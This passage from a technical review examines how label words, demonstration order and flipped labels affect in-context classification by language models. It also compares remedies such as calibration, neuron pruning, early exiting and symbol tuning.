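The evidence that retrieved news helps is stronger. The best pseudo-labels beat the run without demonstrations by 0.046, about two and a half standard errors, though some of that gain may come from the Wikipedia passages, if those runs included them. Removing the demonstrations from the complete detector lowered its accuracy on Twitter16 from 0.772 to 0.680. Zhou and colleagues did not run the complete detector with "real" and "fake" as first-round labels, so it is unknown how much the synonyms contribute to its final accuracy.

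In the later rounds, copying may even help. After the first round, 75.8% of the labels in the clean pool were correct, well above Llama's accuracy, so a model that copied the label of a closely related post would often improve its answer. Llama's reported accuracy rose from 0.604 to 0.674 in the second round, when it began to see these labels.

### Original, inverted and abstract labels for illicit promotion

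*Seeing the Unseen* tested label words on a different moderation problem, detecting the promotion of illegal goods and services on Twitter and in search results. It used two balanced datasets. The binary one has 5,600 texts, half benign and half illicit. The other has 6,500 texts in 13 classes, including drugs, gambling, weapons, fraud and a benign class. About two thirds of the second dataset is in Chinese and a fifth is in English.

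The researchers tested Mistral-7B-Instruct with three kinds of label: the original words, "benign" and "illicit"; the same words swapped; and the abstract labels 0 and 1 or A and B. They labelled the demonstrations correctly under each scheme, whereas MRCD used random labels.

In the binary task, the original label words did best with fewer than 16 demonstrations, while exchanged and abstract labels did poorly. With 32 or more, the other labels caught up and sometimes did slightly better. In the 13-class task, the original names stayed well ahead of abstract labels regardless of the number of demonstrations. The paper plots these results without listing the scores, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

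The researchers attribute the difference to how hard it is to map examples to labels. With two classes, the model has to learn only one arbitrary distinction, and simple symbols may make that easier. With 13 classes, names such as "gambling" give the model a concept to connect with each group of examples.

The number of possible mappings supports this explanation. Two labels can be matched to two classes in only two ways, so one reliable example is enough to settle the mapping, whereas 13 labels can be matched to 13 classes in 13! ways, or about 6.2 billion. But the 13-class task also has fewer examples per class. If 32 demonstrations are spread evenly, each class gets two or three, compared with 16 in the binary task. Giving all 13 classes 16 examples each would take 208 demonstrations, so abstract labels might still catch up in a longer prompt.

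The binary result also helps interpret the claim in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models cannot flip their labels. That paper used at most eight demonstrations, fewer than it took for exchanged labels to catch up in the illicit-promotion test. On its hate-speech dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 66.4% of the time with no demonstrations, 66.8% with eight correct ones and 53.7% with eight flipped ones. In the other 46.3% of cases with flipped demonstrations, its answers matched the flipped labels.

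If the researchers retrieved similar demonstrations here, as they did in their previous test, Mistral could have succeeded with exchanged labels just by copying the closest example's label. But copying alone can't explain the 13-class result, because a model that only copied would do equally well with names and abstract labels.

Another test in the same study suggests the models can copy in this way. The researchers put an exact copy of the test text, correctly labelled, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small kept nearly perfect accuracy, whereas Mistral reached only about 94% on the binary task with 200 ordinary examples. The models probably used the copy's label, but the researchers didn't test a wrong label on the copy, so the result can't distinguish copying from correct judgement.

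### Sensitivity to missing labels and order

Unlabelled examples had opposite effects in the two moderation studies. In the fake-news comparison, retrieved news without labels gave slightly higher accuracy than no demonstrations, 0.578 against 0.562. For illicit promotion, Mistral did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with no examples, and it wrongly flagged 42% of benign texts, compared with 8% when the examples had labels. A prompt full of unlabelled advertisements for drugs and gambling may bias the model towards flagging the next text.

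In the illicit-promotion study, Mistral's binary F1 had a standard deviation of 0.031 when the same four demonstrations were put in different orders. The standard deviation was 0.048 with eight demonstrations and 0.006 with 64. MRCD uses four demonstrations, and its reported advantage for synonyms is only 0.019 in accuracy. The measure, model and task are different, but variation of this size is a good reason to repeat a label comparison over several orders and several random draws of labels.

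The order of the examples can also change which mistakes a moderator makes. When the illicit examples came last, Mistral flagged many more benign texts. Putting the benign examples last reduced these false alarms but risked missing illicit texts.

### Other applied comparisons of label words

Other recent studies have changed the label words in practical classification tasks, mostly to codes or the names of other categories. These changes test how much a model relies on a category's name.

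*Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) developed prompts to find sexist and misogynistic comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The models had trouble with a category called "Victim Blaming". After the researchers renamed it "Deflection" and later "Dismissing", all three models identified cases of it for the first time. But "Dismissing" is a broader category, and the researchers also improved the examples, so the new name may not have caused the better results.

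Political scientists have tested category names more systematically. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) introduced seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook's instructions or relies on what it already associates with a concept. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, applied similar tests to news reports about one political actor's behaviour toward another. The categories depend on details that their names can obscure. If a prisoner announces a hunger strike, the correct label is "threaten"; if the prisoner carries it out, "protest"; and if the prisoner ends it after negotiations, "yield".

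He and colleagues replaced the 15 category names with codes such as "LABEL_1". In a separate test, they gave each definition the name of another category. The table shows averages for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 312 reports. The first column is accuracy and the others are F1 scores, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

| Prompt | Original names | Codes | Names exchanged |
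|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples without full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Detailed definitions and coding rules | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Detailed definitions, with reasoning before the answer | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |

Codes lowered scores much less when the prompt defined the categories. Labelled examples alone were a poor substitute for names, as in the 13-class test of illicit promotion. The low scores with exchanged names are harder to interpret, because the instructions and some definitions still used the old names. A model that gave an old label may have been following those parts of the prompt.

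He and colleagues also reversed the order of the codebook entries without changing any names or definitions. With the detailed codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, but accuracy moved only from 0.619 to 0.625. If changing the labels in the fake-news prompts altered the same share of answers, the answers for about 300 posts would change, and a net gain of 27 would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

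Mishra and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of a category's name from the effect of copying labels. They repeated their test, in which the definitions were swapped but the examples kept their old labels, using neutral identifiers instead of the category names. The table gives F1 scores against the new definitions.

| Dataset and model | Old example labels, familiar names | Old example labels, neutral names | Matching example labels, familiar names |
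|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.529 |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.433 | 0.538 | 0.563 |
| Protests, Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.567 |
| Protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.279 | 0.454 | 0.597 |
| Violence, Mistral-7B | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.739 |
| Violence, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.392 | 0.418 | 0.793 |

On the protest reports, neutral names alone closed 75% of the gap between the first and last columns for Mistral and 55% for Llama. The ordinary meanings of "protest" and "rally" had evidently made it much harder for the models to follow the new definitions. On the violence reports, neutral names closed less than 10% of the gap for either model, while correcting the example labels roughly doubled the scores. Renaming the categories would do little there because the models were mainly following the labels on similar reports.

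## Other ways to reduce copying

Several remedies keep the label words but correct the output probabilities, change the network or its training, or rearrange the prompt. Most of their tests used correctly labelled demonstrations, so the results show whether a remedy raises accuracy, but seldom whether it stops a model from repeating a wrong label.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues, who described majority and recency bias in GPT-3, also proposed a correction for them. They replace the test input with a text that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. A model without any bias would find the labels equally likely. They then divide each label's probability for a real input by its probability for "N/A" and choose the largest result:

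ŷ = argmax over y of P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C).

Here x is the test input and C is the rest of the prompt, including the demonstrations.

With one negative and one positive film review as demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% for "N/A" and "Negative" the other 38.2%. Suppose it then gives a real review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". In terms of the margin, calibration subtracts a constant:

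ln(0.58 / 0.42) − ln(0.618 / 0.382) ≈ 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16 nats.

A constant correction can work well when the bias shifts every answer by about the same amount. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave far too many positive answers at the usual threshold of 50%. Requiring a probability of 68% for "Positive" would have made it 94% accurate.

Calibration helped most where the bias was strong. On the dataset with 14 topics, it raised GPT-3's accuracy with one example from 25.9% to 61.6%. On news topics with four examples, it raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. The same model already classified 93.6% of film reviews correctly and gained less than one percentage point.

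The text that replaces the input is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two match exactly, so the model favours "entailment" and the correction adds a new bias. In the original tests on film reviews with one example, the choice of text also affected accuracy, which was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" and 79.4% with "the man."

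### Correcting for the subject matter

The words typical of a task can also bias the model towards one label. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in a collection of tweets, about half of which were hate speech. After a string of random English words, GPT-J gave "neutral" and "hate" about equal probability. After random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. This is an effect of the word-meaning prior, since the model associates the vocabulary of such tweets with the word "hate" even when the words form no sentence.

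Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts. It draws 20 such strings, each as long as an average input, and averages the probability the model gives each label across them. It then divides each label's probability on the real input by that average. The texts don't need labels, and about 50 are enough for a stable estimate.

The next table gives average F1 scores on three tweet datasets with strong biases of this kind, for hate speech, irony and offensive language.

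| Model and number of demonstrations | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J, 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Calibration with "N/A" lowered the score in four of the six rows. Adding more demonstrations did not remove the bias in either model. The advantage of domain words was smaller on datasets where the vocabulary did not favour any label.

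In the same study, GPT-J without calibration classified the hateful tweets better with "favor" and "against" or with "X" and "Y" than with "neutral" and "hate". After domain-context calibration, "neutral" and "hate" did best. Both changing the label words and calibrating removed the bias, but changing the words also removed some useful information. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to new label words could therefore come from removing a fixed bias, which calibration can do without changing the words. The comparison covers one model and one dataset.

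### Calibration from the demonstrations themselves

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* that the subject matter of the demonstrations also influences the model's answer. They asked GPT-J to sort an article about a video game into world, sports, business or technology news, with one demonstration per class in each prompt. GPT-J answered "business" when all the demonstrations related to business and "sports" when they all related to sport. Both answers were wrong, and neither majority nor recency bias can explain the difference, because the prompts had the same labels in the same order.

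Their in-context calibration estimates this influence from the demonstrations. It removes each demonstration in turn and has the model predict a label for its text from the remaining ones. It then repeats the prediction with the words of the text in random order. If Pᵢ is the first set of label probabilities for demonstration i and Sᵢ the second, the correction for K demonstrations is

ŷ = argmax over y of P(y | x, C) / [ (1/K) Σᵢ (λPᵢ(y) + (1 − λ)Sᵢ(y)) ].

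Jang and colleagues usually set λ to 0.5. Eight demonstrations require 16 extra predictions, but the result applies to every test input with the same prompt.

Across 27 datasets, the method raised GPT-J's average F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 with the original labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with random numbers as labels. Replacing the shuffled texts with "N/A" gave only 0.49 and 0.38, and replacing them with random words from the test set gave 0.57 and 0.46. The method also improved Llama-2-70B by 15% with the original labels and 9% with numbers.

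The gain with numbers is more interesting because a number has no helpful meaning, so the model must use the demonstrated pairs. In-context calibration also did better than the other two methods when the researchers swapped the labels among the classes. It therefore seems to help models follow the demonstrations. That is useful when the labels are right, but when they are wrong, a user needs the model to disregard them.

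### Why a fixed correction cannot undo neighbour copying

Liu applied contextual calibration to prompts in which every demonstration had the same wrong label, and reports that it left a gap of 40 percentage points. This was for Pythia-1B on the task with dogs and cats, where calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 60%. Liu seems to measure the gap from 100%, but Pythia-1B labelled only 56% of dogs correctly even with balanced labels, so calibration had restored accuracy to about its normal level.

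In two other tasks, accuracy stayed at 0% on negation and rose from 0% to 100% on arithmetic. Liu gives no scores with balanced labels for either task, so it is unclear whether Pythia-1B could do the negation task at all. If these scores cover only one class, as Liu's main results do, a correction strong enough to reverse every answer would also produce the 100% on arithmetic.

Calibration can counter unanimous labels because they shift the prediction for every input in the same direction, but it can't counter neighbour copying. The table gives values in nats for two invented reviews, with positive numbers favouring "great". Each review has a near-duplicate in the prompt with the wrong label.

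| Test review | Model's own judgement | Fixed bias | Copying | Margin | Margin after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, near-duplicate labelled "great" | −1.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Favourable, near-duplicate labelled "terrible" | +1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Calibration removes the bias of 0.5 nats exactly, but both answers are still wrong. Correcting the first would require subtracting more than 1.5 nats, and correcting the second would require adding more than 0.5 nats, so no single correction fixes both. Domain-context and in-context calibration have the same limitation, because they also apply one correction per label to every input.

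If a program retrieves new demonstrations for each input, the correction will change with the prompt. But "N/A" resembles none of the retrieved texts, so it can't be used to measure how strongly the model copies from the closest one. Calibration could even do harm. Suppose all eight retrieved reports have the label "protest" because the new report also describes a protest. In a choice between two labels, the model may then give "protest" 90% for "N/A", and calibration would subtract ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats from the log-odds of the right answer. This problem didn't arise in the three calibration studies because their demonstrations were drawn at random.

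### Pruning neurons that favour copying

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) change the network instead of its output. They define copying bias as giving a wrong answer that appears among the answers in the prompt. This definition doesn't depend on how similar the examples are, so their copying bias is closer to label-set restriction than to the copy effect.

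Their method removes neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, in four steps.

1. **Make prompts that punish copying.** Each of 400 prompts gives two words with their numbers of vowels and asks for the number in a third word. The right answer always differs from the two in the prompt, so a copied answer is always wrong.
2. **Score the neurons.** On prompts where the model copied, the program scales each neuron's weights from zero up to their real values in 20 steps. It adds up the effect of each step on the gap between the copied and the correct answer. This technique is called integrated gradients.
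3. **Choose how many to remove.** The program tries removing the highest-scoring 1 to 10% of neurons in one layer at a time. It keeps the setting that gives the best accuracy on 100 of the vowel prompts that it did not use for scoring.
4. **Prune.** It sets the weights of those neurons to zero and uses the same pruned model for every other task.

For a neuron with weight w, the score for one copied answer is

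w ∫₀¹ ∂|Δ(αw)| / ∂w dα,

where Δ(αw) is the probability of the copied answer minus that of the correct one when the weight is multiplied by α.

Ali and colleagues tested GPT-2, BLOOM, OPT, Llama and Mamba models with up to 8 billion parameters on 18 tasks, such as forming plurals, naming capitals and finding the largest number in a list. The gains were largest for small models with few examples. With one example, OPT-350M's accuracy at turning letters into capitals rose from 24% to 51%, while removing the same number of random neurons left it at 23%. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on word-form tasks rose from 68% to 73% with one example and from 89% to 90% with four. In an object-counting test with four examples, copied answers fell from 24% to 15% of Llama-3-8B's errors.

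The benefit for classification was small. With two film reviews as examples, Llama-2-7B improved from 87.3% to 89.8%, but with four or six it gained only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The definition of copying bias is also hard to apply to such tasks, because once a prompt contains both sentiment labels, every wrong choice between them counts as a copy, whatever caused it. All the demonstrations were correct, so the experiments don't show whether a pruned model would still repeat a wrong label from a near-duplicate example.

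The paper describes the losses as minimal. This is fair for most of the models, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose by less than 2%. But Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose by 12%, from 5.18 to 5.82, though its scores on a test of general knowledge changed by at most 0.3 points. Pruning evidently doesn't remove the ability to copy, since the related Llama-3.1-Instruct could still find and repeat facts in long documents, averaging 98.2% after pruning and 98.4% before.

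It is also unclear how the method works, since most evidence links copying to attention heads rather than MLPs. Ali and colleagues found that the strongest induction heads contributed slightly more after pruning. They also extracted the internal state that represents the task, and the states from pruned models produced more accurate answers. Pruning may therefore help a model recognise the task, which would make it less likely to copy an answer from the prompt.

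### Stopping before the last layer

Halawi's group had improved GPT-J's answers to prompts with wrong labels by stopping the computation after a fixed layer. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) let the stopping point depend on the input. From the middle layer onward, their program computes the label probabilities after each layer and accepts the most probable label as soon as its probability reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the program uses the model's answer to the prompt without the demonstrations.

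Wynn and colleagues tested this on eight classification tasks and four Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made the wrong demonstrations by systematically swapping labels. To keep the models from relying on memorised datasets, they used arbitrary label words such as "river" and "stone" and explained in the instructions what each one stood for. They also applied contextual calibration, because the probabilities in the middle layers were unstable without it. When the labels were wrong, stopping early was more accurate than running the full model on most of the datasets, over a broad range of thresholds. At some thresholds, stopping early also kept at least 95% of the gain from correct demonstrations.

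To choose the threshold, the program compares the early answers with the model's answers without demonstrations on a sample of labelled cases. The loss is 1 if only the early answer is wrong, −1 if only the answer without demonstrations is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the average loss on new cases of the same kind will stay below a limit the user sets.

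This average covers prompts with correct and wrong labels together. Suppose half the prompts have wrong labels, which lower accuracy by 15 points, and the other half have correct labels, which raise it by 10. The average loss is (0.15 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.025, which is within a limit of 0.05 even though the loss with wrong labels is 0.15. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for wrong demonstrations alone, and in some of their experiments the loss on those exceeded the limit.

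Early stopping can treat each input differently, so it avoids the main limitation of calibration. But the researchers kept the test input out of the demonstrations to prevent copying, and their wrong labels all followed one rule. The results therefore concern a model that learns a false rule. A single mislabelled near-duplicate of the test input might affect the middle layers differently.

### Training on arbitrary labels

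*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) proposes fine-tuning a model on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols in place of the original labels. The symbols' meanings give no clue to the task, so the model has to work out from the examples which texts go with which symbol. Ordinary instruction tuning, by contrast, mostly uses meaningful labels and made Flan-PaLM rely on them more.

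Symbol tuning should reduce the influence of the word-meaning prior, and the paper reports that it improves in-context learning. There is less reason to expect it to reduce neighbour copying. If the training demonstrations have correct labels, the symbol beside the most similar text will often be the right answer, so training may reward the model for copying it. A model that attends more closely to the demonstrated pairs may also be more likely to follow incorrect pairs.

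Later training experiments have tried to reduce copying more directly. One of these, HAPAX, severely hurt performance on ordinary classification. Malu and colleagues used a mix of random and similar demonstrations, but did not test this approach on ordinary classification.

### Balancing and ordering the prompt

The easiest remedy is to show every label equally often. This removes majority bias because no label appears more often than another, but the gain in accuracy can be small. In the film-review test by Ali and colleagues, balancing the labels raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.1% with two examples and made almost no difference with four or six.

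Balancing the labels doesn't remove the effect of example order. When Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 one negative review followed by one positive review, its accuracy was 88.5%. When they reversed the two reviews, accuracy fell to 51.3%. Liu suggests adding a correctly labelled example at the end, which uses recency bias to counter a one-sided prompt, but the added label then biases every answer towards itself.

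Averaging the margin over prompts with different last labels would be safer. If recency adds r nats to the margin when the last label is "great" and subtracts r when it is "terrible", the two effects cancel in the average. This takes twice as much compute, and recency may not shift the margin equally for both words.

Balancing the classes also has a drawback when the demonstrations are nearest neighbours. On the violence reports of Mishra and colleagues, much of the retrieved examples' usefulness came from the labels they shared. Balancing would replace close matches with more distant ones, and the closest match would remain in the prompt, where the model could still copy its label.

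### The remedies compared

The table includes synonym labelling for comparison. "Label probabilities" means that the user can see how probable the model finds each permitted answer.

| Remedy | Access needed | Behaviour addressed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities | Majority and recency bias, preference for a label word | Large gains for GPT-3 on several tasks, but losses where "N/A" is not neutral |
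| Domain-context calibration | Label probabilities and about 50 unlabelled texts | The same biases and the average effect of the task's vocabulary | Gains of roughly 10 to 15 points on three strongly biased tweet datasets |
| In-context calibration | Label probabilities and two extra predictions per demonstration | Influence of the demonstrations' subject matter, word-meaning prior | Gains on 27 datasets with original and unrelated labels |
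| Neuron pruning | Model weights | Wrong answers taken from the prompt | Large gains for small models, small ones for sentiment; no test with wrong labels |
| Early stopping | Internal states and labelled cases | Following systematically wrong labels | Better accuracy with exchanged labels on most of eight tasks; the guarantee covers only the average |
| Symbol tuning | Fine-tuning | Word-meaning prior | Better in-context learning; effect on neighbour copying unknown |
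| Balanced labels | Labelled examples of every class | Majority bias | Gain of 0.8 points with two examples, almost none with more |
| Correct last example | One labelled example | One-sided labels, through recency bias | 0% to 100% in one test that scored only one class |
| Synonym labelling | Label probabilities | Neighbour copying | Better results with random labels; no direct measurement of copying |
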